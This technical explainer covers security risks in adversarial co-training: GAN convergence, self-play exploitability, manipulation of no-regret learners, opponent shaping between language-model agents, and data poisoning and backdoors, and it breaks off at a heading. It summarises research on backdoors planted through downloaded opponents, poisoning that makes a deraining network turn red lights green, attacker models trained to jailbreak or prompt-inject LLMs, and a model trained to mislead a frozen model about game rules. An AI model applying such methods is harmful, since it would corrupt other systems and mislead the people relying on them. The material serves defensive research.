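# Securing machine-learning systems that train models against each other

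## How models are trained against each other and who might attack them

Adversarial co-training means training two or more machine-learning models together, where each model's reward depends at least partly on another's failure. In ordinary training, a model learns from fixed examples or a fixed environment, but in co-training, what it learns from changes as the other models learn. The idea dates back to at least the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel had a checkers program play against itself. Developers now use it to build game agents that beat the best humans, to speed up image, video and music generators, and to make language models harder to manipulate.

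Training models against each other also gives outsiders more ways to attack. Someone who controls part of one model's input, or who supplies one of the models, can influence what the other model learns, sometimes without direct access to it. How this works depends on the kind of contest.

### A generator against a discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator takes a latent vector, which is just a list of random numbers, and turns it into a sample, say a picture of a face. The discriminator takes a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture came from the real training data. Goodfellow and colleagues likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. (Neither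 network intends anything. To "fool" the discriminator only means that changes to the generator's parameters have pushed the discriminator's output up.)

Both networks train on one formula, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real sample from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, $z$ is a latent vector from the distribution $p_z$, $G(z)$ is the sample that the generator makes from $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term is highest when the discriminator $D$ gives real samples scores near 1, and the second when it gives generated samples scores near 0. The generator can lower $V$ only through the second term, because the first doesn't depend on it.

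Suppose the discriminator scores every real sample 0.9 and every generated one 0.2. Then $V$ is $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8$, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every sample, $V$ falls to $2 \ln 0.5$, or about −1.39.

One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of latent vectors, and run the latent vectors through the generator.
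2. Hold the generator fixed and change the discriminator's parameters by a small step in the direction that raises $V$.
3. Draw new latent vectors, hold the discriminator fixed, and change the generator's parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the second term.

Then the round starts again. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step, but used one in their experiments because it took the least computation. The generator never receives real pictures and learns about the data only through the discriminator, so someone who corrupts the real samples in the first step can corrupt the generator as well.

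In practice, the first fakes are so bad that the discriminator scores them near 0, where $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat, so the generator gets almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. When the discriminator gives a fake a score of 0.01, this version gives the generator a gradient about a hundred times as strong, and the two networks still settle at the same point.

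Where is that point? For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. If some picture is three times as likely under the real data as under the generator, the right score is 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best when the two distributions match exactly, at which point the score is ½ everywhere and $V$ is $-\log 4$, the −1.39 from above. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round. Real networks satisfy neither assumption, and real training runs can fail to converge.

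GANs once generated whole pictures and video clips on their own. According to the overview in *One-Forcing* (2026), researchers now mostly use the discriminator to finish training a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. That is slow, so developers train a fast "student" that needs only a few steps, using a discriminator that measures how far the student's output is from real data. ByteDance put its image generator Seedream 4.0 through two such adversarial stages, and with some other speed-ups it makes a 2K image in about 1.4 seconds, according to *Seedream 4.0* (2025). The Kandinsky developers first cut their video model to 16 network evaluations, which lowered picture quality, and then added a discriminator stage to repair it (*Kandinsky 5.0*, 2025). In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training twice, once in the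 component that compresses the audio and again at the end to cut the number of generation steps. They published the weights of their small and medium models, so anyone can examine them.

The discriminator can also do nearly all the teaching. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DMAD*, gave theirs two outputs: one separates the student's samples from real data, the other separates them from samples by the slow teacher model. The student trains on those two outputs and nothing else. The method rests on the 2014 formula for $D^*$, which rearranges to

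$$\log \frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_g(x)$$

so that following the slope of the left-hand side moves the student towards samples that are more common in the target data than in its own output. When Yu and colleagues removed the real-data output from a four-step version of the image model SDXL, its FID (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) rose from 14.47 to 21.37. For security this means that outside material enters at two places, the real images and the stored teacher samples, and that both feed straight into what the student learns.

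### An agent against copies of itself

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more of them. In self-play, the agent also serves as its own opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the method's successes.

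They also give a general version of the training loop, in which the developer keeps a population of policies. A new policy trains against opponents from that population and then joins it. The developer measures how the members do against each other and uses the results to decide how often each serves as an opponent in the next iteration. The simplest forms of self-play skip most of this and just play the newest version against itself.

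Models trained against each other use their opponents' behaviour as training data. A developer who wants to know what a self-play agent learned from therefore has to identify the opponents it played.

### A language model that attacks another

One model writes prompts meant to make a second model misbehave, and the second learns to resist them. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) first train the attacker alone, on single messages and then on longer conversations. They then alternate between updating the attacker and updating the defender. Other language models act as judges and score the outputs on several criteria besides safety, because a defender that refused every request would resist every attack but be useless.

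Whether an answer counts as harmful is a judgement, and if another model makes it, that model can be wrong. The other two cases don't have this problem, because the rules of Go determine who won, and a GAN's label of "real" or "generated" depends only on where the sample came from.

OpenAI already uses this kind of training for its products. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model together with a set of defenders, then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find hidden instructions that hijack its browser agent. Some experimental evidence supports letting both sides learn. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that defenders trained against a changing attacker were more robust than defenders trained against a static one.

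### Equilibrium and exploitability

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Go is zero-sum, and so is the original form of the GAN, because one network raises $V$ and the other lowers it. The GAN is no longer exactly zero-sum when the generator uses the stronger-gradient version of its objective. The language-model contest is further from zero-sum, because the defender also earns reward for being useful, which doesn't reduce the attacker's reward.

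Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize a fixed loss function. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that training a GAN is a game instead, because each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot change. The solution is therefore not the minimum of a single function but a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

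Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the related terms for two-player zero-sum games. The best response to a strategy is whatever does best against it. The value of the game, $v^*$, is what a player gets on average when both sides play optimally. Exploitability is the shortfall from that value when a player's strategy $\pi_i$ meets its best response $b(\pi_i)$:

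$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. At equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. If the victim (the model under attack) instead settles on 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so it scores an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game. Always playing rock would score 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors would score 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the victim's exploitability is the 0.1 points a game it loses against that response.

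A designer could easily miss this, because the victim breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, and a long series of test matches against that opponent would show nothing wrong. The all-paper opponent is a terrible player, because anyone who answers with scissors beats it every time. It is an adversarial policy, a strategy that beats one particular victim without being good at the game in general. A win rate is also less informative than it seems, because every move in rock-paper-scissors beats one other and loses to one other, so the moves can't be ranked from weak to strong. Bigger games can contain similar cycles.

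(Papers differ in their bookkeeping. Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over all players, and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does much the same with each player's gain from deviating. If one player uses the 40/30/30 mix and the other plays the equilibrium, the average is 0.05, though the weak strategy still loses 0.1 to its best response.)

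Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games such as Go, which has around $10^{170}$ decision points. Timbers and colleagues point out that fixing one player's strategy turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for a good response to that strategy. Their method learned to exploit an agent they had trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games. Other researchers later beat KataGo, a strong Go program, with opponents trained for that purpose.

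This helps both testers and attackers, since either can do it against a fixed victim. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in theory, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning response. For someone securing a system, this is arguably the more useful measure, since it is closer to the effort an attack would take.

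### The opponent in the design and the attacker outside it

The word "adversary" causes some confusion here. Goodfellow and colleagues use it for the discriminator, which the designer builds, trains and can switch off. The designer has the same control over a past version of a Go agent or a language model that writes attacks in a laboratory. These models are training tools, and the system works better when they are strong. A malicious party, by contrast, is someone who abuses the set-up for their own ends.

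A training opponent is usually easy to tell apart from an attacker, but an opponent that comes from outside can be both. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer who downloads a ready-made opponent to train an agent against. The opponent sees only its own observations and makes only legal moves, as an honest one would, but its supplier uses those moves to teach the agent a hidden weakness.

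What such a person can do depends on where they stand, and four terms describe most of it:

- **Poisoning** is tampering with the training data, or with the training process itself, so that the trained model misbehaves.
- A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger, such as a mark on an image or a sequence of moves in a game.
- **Membership inference** is finding out whether a given record, for instance one patient's scan, was in a model's training data.
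- An **adaptive attack** is an attack that someone designs or trains anew against the very defence under test.

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and change, and what they want. The table gives a rough threat model for each position. In federated training, shown in the second row, participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them.

| Position | Access | Likely aim |
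|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Adds or alters some training samples, sometimes without control over their labels | Poison the model or plant a backdoor |
| Participant in federated training | Receives the shared model, trains on private data, sends back updates | Poison the shared model, plant a backdoor, or learn about other participants' data |
| Supplier of an opponent | Chooses the opponent's legal moves and sees only what the opponent sees | Plant a backdoor in the learning agent |
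| Supplier of a finished model | Sets the model's parameters, and perhaps the code that comes with them | Pass on a model with a backdoor |
| User or opponent after release | Sends inputs or plays games; also has the parameters if the developer published them | Make the model fail or lose, set off a backdoor, or infer membership |

The access column largely follows *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are unusual in requiring control both during training, to plant the behaviour, and after release, to present the trigger. Different people can do the two steps. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, any later opponent who knows the trigger can use the backdoor, even if they had no part in planting it.

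A threat model needs to be realistic about what an attacker can access. Liu and colleagues reviewed earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learners and found that most assumed the attacker could rewrite the victim's observations or rewards during training, or even its policy. In one, the attacker puts a coloured block into what the agent sees and changes its reward to match. Liu and colleagues argue that someone with that much control over a training run hardly needs a backdoor. Assuming too much access can lead a designer to protect the training server but overlook attacks through a downloaded opponent.

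It is sensible, however, to assume that attackers know the system well. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can at most query it and see the answers, with gray-box cases in between. They place adaptive attacks at the white-box end because the attacker knows which defences are in place. The widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that cryptographers can often give for their schemes, so most defences are justified by experiments, and a new attack can defeat them. An attack success rate measured with older attacks is therefore at best a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

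## Why a model in training can be steered by its opponent

An opponent that makes only legal moves can still influence what a model learns in co-training. This is partly because training models against each other often doesn't converge, even when nobody interferes.

### Training that circles the equilibrium

The simplest example has one number on each side. One player controls $x$ and tries to make $f(x,y) = xy$ small, while the other controls $y$ and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, since neither player can change the product alone while the other's number is 0. Suppose that both follow their gradients at the same time, with a step of 0.1:

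$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t$$

From the point (1, 0) they move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2), so they start to go round the equilibrium. Squaring both updates and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + 0.1^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2) = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by 1% a step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. A smaller step slows the spiral but can't reverse it. According to *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), plain gradient play does not converge on any bilinear problem of this kind.

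*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses the same example as a toy GAN and compares some remedies. If the players take turns, $x$ and $y$ stay bounded but keep circling, and their average position approaches the equilibrium. With simultaneous steps, even the average diverges. Another remedy is extrapolation, where both players take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and apply it from where they started. This multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 0.99 a step, so after 100 steps it is 37% of its starting value. On a standard set of small images, GANs trained with such techniques scored 4–6% better than an earlier method on two common quality measures.

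This means that swings in a GAN's losses are poor evidence of tampering, because they also occur without an attacker. It also means that the released model can depend on when training happened to stop.

### Beating every past opponent

Self-play has a related problem because it relies on the game being transitive, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the result of a match between agents $v$ and $w$ depends only on $f(v) - f(w)$. An agent that beats the best opponent so far then also beats all the weaker ones. The paper proves that every game of the kind it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

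The "disc game" is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent $v$ scores $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$ against agent $w$. If three agents sit on a circle of radius 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by 0.87. A self-play run can go round this circle forever, with each new agent beating the one before it, without getting stronger overall.

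Testing against a fixed pool of opponents also can't rule out a cycle. If a developer has only seen rock and paper, paper looks unbeatable, and more matches between the two won't reveal scissors. An agent that beats all its past versions can therefore still lose to a new opponent, especially one trained to beat it.

How much this matters depends on the game and on the agent's skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examined nine real games and found that cycles are generally widest at intermediate skill and shrink towards the equilibrium. Very strong agents may therefore be less vulnerable, although KataGo was very strong and still lost to opponents trained to beat it.

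The standard remedy is to train against a mixture of past agents instead of only the latest. In fictitious play, for example, each new agent learns a best response to an even mixture of all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues tried three such mixtures in two games about dividing limited resources, and all three produced populations that beat the final self-play agent. Some of the advantage seems to come from keeping old agents. When the researchers kept every self-play agent in one of the games, Colonel Blotto, that population slightly outperformed two of the three mixture methods.

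### Exploiting the learning rule

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an opponent that plans, unlike those considered so far. Two players repeat the same game for $T$ rounds. One is a learner that follows some algorithm, and the other is a strategic player who knows this.

A learner's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all rounds and what the learner actually earned:

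$$\text{Reg} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t} \right)$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward action $i$ would have brought in round $t$, and $i_t$ is the action the learner chose. A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its regret per round goes to zero.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It allows a different replacement for each action, such as "paper wherever I played scissors, but leave the rest alone":

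$$\text{Reg}_{\text{swap}} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t} \right)$$

where $\pi$ is the rule that replaces each action.

The strategic player's benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the most it could earn in a single round if it first announced its strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and the learner then gave its best response. Deng and colleagues proved that the strategic player can get as close as it likes to $V$ per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. It only has to keep playing a mix almost identical to the one that earns $V$. $V$ is at least as much as the strategic player would earn at a Nash equilibrium, and often more.

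Against some learners it can earn more. A mean-based learner nearly always plays an action whose total reward so far would have been the highest, or close to it. Many popular no-regret algorithms work like this, including Multiplicative Weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Deng and colleagues used the following game, where each cell gives the strategic player's payoff and then the learner's. (The 0.1 stands for a small reward that shrinks as $T$ grows.)

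| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the strategic player commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the strategic player loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets 0 when the learner plays Left and at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right.

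Now let it play 1,000 rounds against an idealized learner that always picks the action with the highest running total (ignoring ties):

1. For 500 rounds the strategic player chooses Top. Left's total rises to 50, Right's stays at 0 and Mid's falls to −500. The learner plays Left, and the strategic player earns nothing.
2. It then switches to Bottom. Left's total drops by 1 a round, so the learner keeps playing Left for another 50 rounds.
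3. For the last 450 rounds Right has the highest total, and the learner plays it. The strategic player earns 2 points a round, 900 in all.

That is an average of 0.9 a round in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. The first phase made this possible by leaving Mid, the best response to Bottom, with a deficit of 500 that it only makes up in the last round.

The learner's regret doesn't reflect any of this. The learner won 50 points on Left, lost them and then earned 0 on Right, for a total of 0. The best single action, Mid or Right, would also have earned 0, so the learner's regret is zero. But its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned one more point in every round the learner played Right.

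### Which learners cap the gain

This wouldn't have worked against a learner with low swap regret. Deng and colleagues proved that the strategic player can't average more than $V$ against such a learner in the long run. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, low swap regret means that the action in each group was close to the best response to the strategic player's mix of actions in those rounds. Each group then looks like a Stackelberg game, in which the strategic player can get at most $V$ a round.

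The same cap holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. It also holds in constant-sum games, including zero-sum games, because every point the strategic player gains is a point the learner loses.

The cap applies only to the average, though. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers a goalkeeper who learns from a kicker's past penalties. A kicker who knows the learning rule can still collect a total surplus that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, which would be on the order of 100 points in 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round. Random errors in the goalkeeper's records don't reliably prevent this. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that in games that aren't zero-sum, finding a nearly optimal plan against a mean-based learner is computationally intractable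 in the worst case unless P = NP. I wouldn't count on this difficulty as a defence, since the plan above needed hardly any computation and still earned 900 points.

The basic result also assumes one learner and one simultaneous choice per round. In poker or bargaining, players act in sequence or hold private information, and swap regret has no single clear definition. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a version for such games called profile swap regret. It proves that a learner is safe from this kind of manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, and gives an efficient algorithm that achieves this.

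Several learners facing one strategic player are harder to protect than a single learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the player can sometimes manipulate the learners as a group even if each has low swap regret. Protecting the group is possible, but in general it is as hard as computing Nash equilibria, for which nobody knows an efficient method. If the learners can share secret random numbers, they can act as one player and this difficulty disappears. A developer who runs all the learners could arrange that, but competing companies probably couldn't.

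### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping applies the same idea to models that learn by gradient steps. An ordinary agent with parameters $\theta^1$ tries to increase its expected return $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ against an opponent with parameters $\theta^2$, and treats $\theta^2$ as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had their agent increase

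$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$$

instead, where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on how the first agent plays, so the agent can adjust $\theta^1$ to push the opponent's learning in a profitable direction. The method, known as LOLA, assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner and doesn't do any shaping of its own. *COLA* (2022) points out that the calculation is inconsistent against any other kind of opponent.

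LOLA needs the opponent's parameters and a lot of computation, which makes it impractical for language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) avoided both problems in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They had two copies of gemma-2-2b, a small language model, play repeated games in blocks of five 20-round episodes. One copy, the opponent, updated its parameters after every episode, while the other, the shaper, updated only after the whole block. The shaper's reward therefore included the effects of its moves on what the opponent learned. Training it did not require the opponent's parameters.

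One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round each. When a shaper played, it earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent earned 0.10. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game with two actions, the shaper won 0.99 a round from its opponent, while two ordinary learners roughly broke even. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the game so far didn't produce the same effect. The experiment used one small model and single-word moves, so it doesn't show how well shaping works in free conversation or on larger models.

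Freezing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily protect it, because a model can also adapt to what it has seen earlier in the same game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models against many opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. The models learned to work out an opponent's strategy and respond to it within a game. The researchers then froze one of these models and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen model's tendency to adapt, extorting it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorting agents trained against each other, they ended up cooperating.

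In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested both an attack and a defence. In their bargaining game, each player holds rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values the coins more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, and after about 50 training steps the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. For example, it insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

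The defence adds a term to the training objective that makes an agent more generous when it has been doing well and less generous when it has been doing badly. The agent also plays against stored past versions of itself. A new agent trained against the defended agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. In a simpler bargaining game, training without the stored versions cut the average reward from 111 to 83, about what purely greedy players earn. Training with the stored versions but without the extra term did no better. The method isn't reliable yet, since 2 of 8 runs ended in greedy play and all three runs with a different model family broke down.

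### From small games to large networks

The theorems don't establish whether a particular large network can be steered. Deng and colleagues' results cover learners that provably have low regret or are provably mean-based, and nobody has proved either property for a language model fine-tuned with standard reinforcement learning. In the matching-pennies experiment, the fine-tuned model had settled into a pattern that lost almost every round when the researchers tested it, whereas a no-regret learner would lose almost nothing per round in the long run.

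Low swap regret is also hard to guarantee when there are many actions. According to *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025), the usual guarantees with $n$ actions grow like $\sqrt{T \log n}$ for ordinary regret and roughly like $\sqrt{nT}$ for swap regret. With a million actions, the swap regret bound is about 270 times as large. If each possible reply is an action, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion actions for two-token replies alone. Other algorithms depend much less on $n$, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially as the permitted swap regret per round shrinks. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that even in small games, the strategic player's extra gain can fade very slowly.

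Researchers have started to build swap regret into the training of neural networks. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) uses it as a training objective and proves that a single-layer network trained on it can reproduce a classic low-swap-regret algorithm. The result doesn't automatically carry over to models with dozens of layers.

The $xy$ example is similarly limited as a model of GANs, whose losses are far more irregular. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studied a class of games closer to GANs and also found cycles, along with runs that diverged or settled at points that aren't equilibria of the game. Averaging is harder to justify too. The theory supports averaging strategies, for instance by storing old networks and picking one at random for each match, but a network made by averaging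 the parameters of two others isn't guaranteed to behave like a mixture of them.

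## Screening the training data

An attacker who can only add or alter training data has to poison the model through the ordinary training procedure. They can't change the loss function or the weights, as the supplier of a finished model could, or flip the discriminator's labels, as a participant in federated training could.

### How poison passes through a GAN

A discriminator can't identify a poisoned image as fake, because every image in the training set is labeled "real", and the discriminator's updates raise the poisoned image's score along with the rest.

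Suppose that 10% of the training pictures show something the developer never wanted, and that the generator doesn't make any such pictures yet. In the 2014 formula for the best discriminator, $p_g$ is then 0 for these pictures, so $D^*$ is 1, the highest possible score. Training therefore rewards the generator for moving its output towards them until they make up 10% of that output too and their score has fallen to ½. Real GANs don't copy their data this exactly, but training pushes them in the same direction.

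In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) used poisoned data to teach a second task to a GAN-trained network that removes raindrops from a car's camera pictures. The network learns from pairs of pictures, one with raindrops and one without. The researchers pasted red traffic lights into the rainy picture and green ones at the same places in the clean picture. After they altered 6.25% of the pairs, with five lights in each, the trained network removed raindrops and also turned red lights green. Another version of the attack made the network change 30 km/h signs to 80 km/h.

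Ding and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which the light changed only if a cartoon pattern was in view. Half of the altered pairs contained the pattern and a light that turned green, and the other half had no pattern and a light that stayed red. In all three versions, picture quality on the original task fell by at most 0.35% on one standard measure and 1.56% on another, so a quality test would hardly have detected the change. They measured how far the output moved towards the attacker's target picture but give no attack success rate, so it isn't clear what share of red lights would turn green.

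The network in this experiment trained on a direct comparison with the clean picture as well as on feedback from the discriminator. The same attack worked on a picture-sharpening network that had no discriminator, although there the researchers altered 20% of the pairs. Training against a discriminator evidently doesn't stop this kind of poisoning, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes the poisoning more effective.

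Rudavskyy and Miri (2022), in *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, aimed their poison at the discriminator itself. The attacker first trains a copy of the victim's GAN, which requires knowing its architecture and settings but not its weights. They then use the copy to make one of two kinds of decoy:

- An **early epoch decoy** is a crude picture from a generator that has trained for only an epoch or two (passes through the data). The attacker adjusts its pixels until the copied discriminator rates it as real.
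- A **downgrade decoy** is a real picture that the attacker adjusts until the copied discriminator gives it a low score.

Either way, the discriminator should learn a distorted standard for good pictures and train the generator to meet it. Rudavskyy and Miri tried both kinds on four types of GAN and two sets of small pictures (handwritten digits and items of clothing), with 10% or 20% of the data poisoned. They trained 50 GANs for each of the 32 combinations. They counted an attack as successful only if the FID scores were clearly worse than those of a clean GAN and also worse than those of a GAN whose training data contained the same amount of plain junk.

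Only 13 of the 32 attacks succeeded. All eight attacks on WGAN-GP, the most advanced of the four types, worked, but none worked on the simplest type. Rudavskyy and Miri suggest that more complex loss functions are easier to attack, but four types are not much evidence for that. They didn't test shares below 10%, so a smaller share might be enough to compromise some GANs.

Defense-GAN, the filter tested, uses a generator trained on clean data to pick out samples that don't fit. It was allowed to discard 20–30% of the good data along with the poison. It stopped every attack except on WGAN-GP with the clothing pictures, where early epoch decoys still worked at 10% and 20%, and downgrade decoys at 20%. The remaining damage was modest, since the median FID at 20% was 130 with early epoch decoys and 119 with plain junk.

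The filter probably did better here than it would in practice. The researchers estimated the scores by assuming that damage grows in proportion to the number of decoys, rather than retraining any GANs on filtered data. The filter also used the same GAN that had produced the decoys. A developer with enough clean data to train such a filter might be better off training the real system on that data alone.

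Checks that use simpler statistics are easier to evade. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features appear together without changing how often each appears. For example, if 50 of 100 portraits show glasses, 50 show a smile and 25 show both, an attacker could raise the number showing both to 45 while keeping the totals for glasses and smiles at 50. The paper proves that such a change is possible and tests the attack on a GAN and a diffusion model. A developer would have to check combinations of features to detect it, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

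### Classifiers trained against an optimizer

Adversarial training hardens a classifier against inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. It has the same min-max form as a GAN:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label for picture $x$, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a perturbation no larger than the budget $\epsilon$. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The inner opponent is an optimizer rather than a second model. It searches for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most for each picture and carries nothing over to the next. This isn't strictly co-training, but an attacker can exploit the opponent's fixed budget.

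*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) analyses a toy problem in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature has an average value of $y$, and many weak ones have an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small, say 0.1. Together, the weak features help predict the label. But an opponent who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can move their average from 0.1 to −0.1 when $y$ is +1, so that they point to the wrong label. Adversarial training on clean data therefore teaches the classifier to ignore the weak features.

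Now the attacker also gets a budget of 0.2 and uses it to push every feature towards the *correct* label. This raises the weak features' average to 0.3. The inner opponent can only lower it to 0.1, so the features still seem reliable during training and the classifier learns to use them. At test time their average is 0.1 again, and an opponent can push it to −0.1. Tao and colleagues proved that this produces the same classifier as ordinary training, with no added robustness. Pushing the features towards the wrong label does no damage in this model.

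A larger training budget fixes the problem. With a budget of 0.3, or $\epsilon + \eta$ in general, the inner opponent can reduce the poisoned features to 0, and the classifier ignores them again. Tao and colleagues proved that, for any data, a budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough against poison of size $\epsilon$. This is because every picture within $\epsilon$ of the clean original is also within $2\epsilon$ of the poisoned version, so training already covers it.

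They then poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures sorted into ten classes, with changes of at most 8/255. Accuracy on normal test pictures rose from 82.17% to 88.07%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. A developer who looked only at normal accuracy would have thought training had gone unusually well.

The attacker in this experiment altered every training picture, which is realistic for, say, a company that releases a whole dataset, but less so for someone who uploads a few pictures. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that changes only a small fraction of the data and leaves the labels correct. The attack controls the classifier's output on one chosen picture instead of weakening the classifier on all pictures.

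The larger budget has limits too. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes an attack called EntF that makes pictures from different classes share features. The attack challenges the earlier consensus that poison can hardly hurt adversarial training when the training budget is at least as large as the poison's. This needn't contradict the $2\epsilon$ proof, which shows that success on the poisoned data carries over to clean data, but doesn't show that training will succeed on the poisoned data.

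### Backdoors in hardened classifiers

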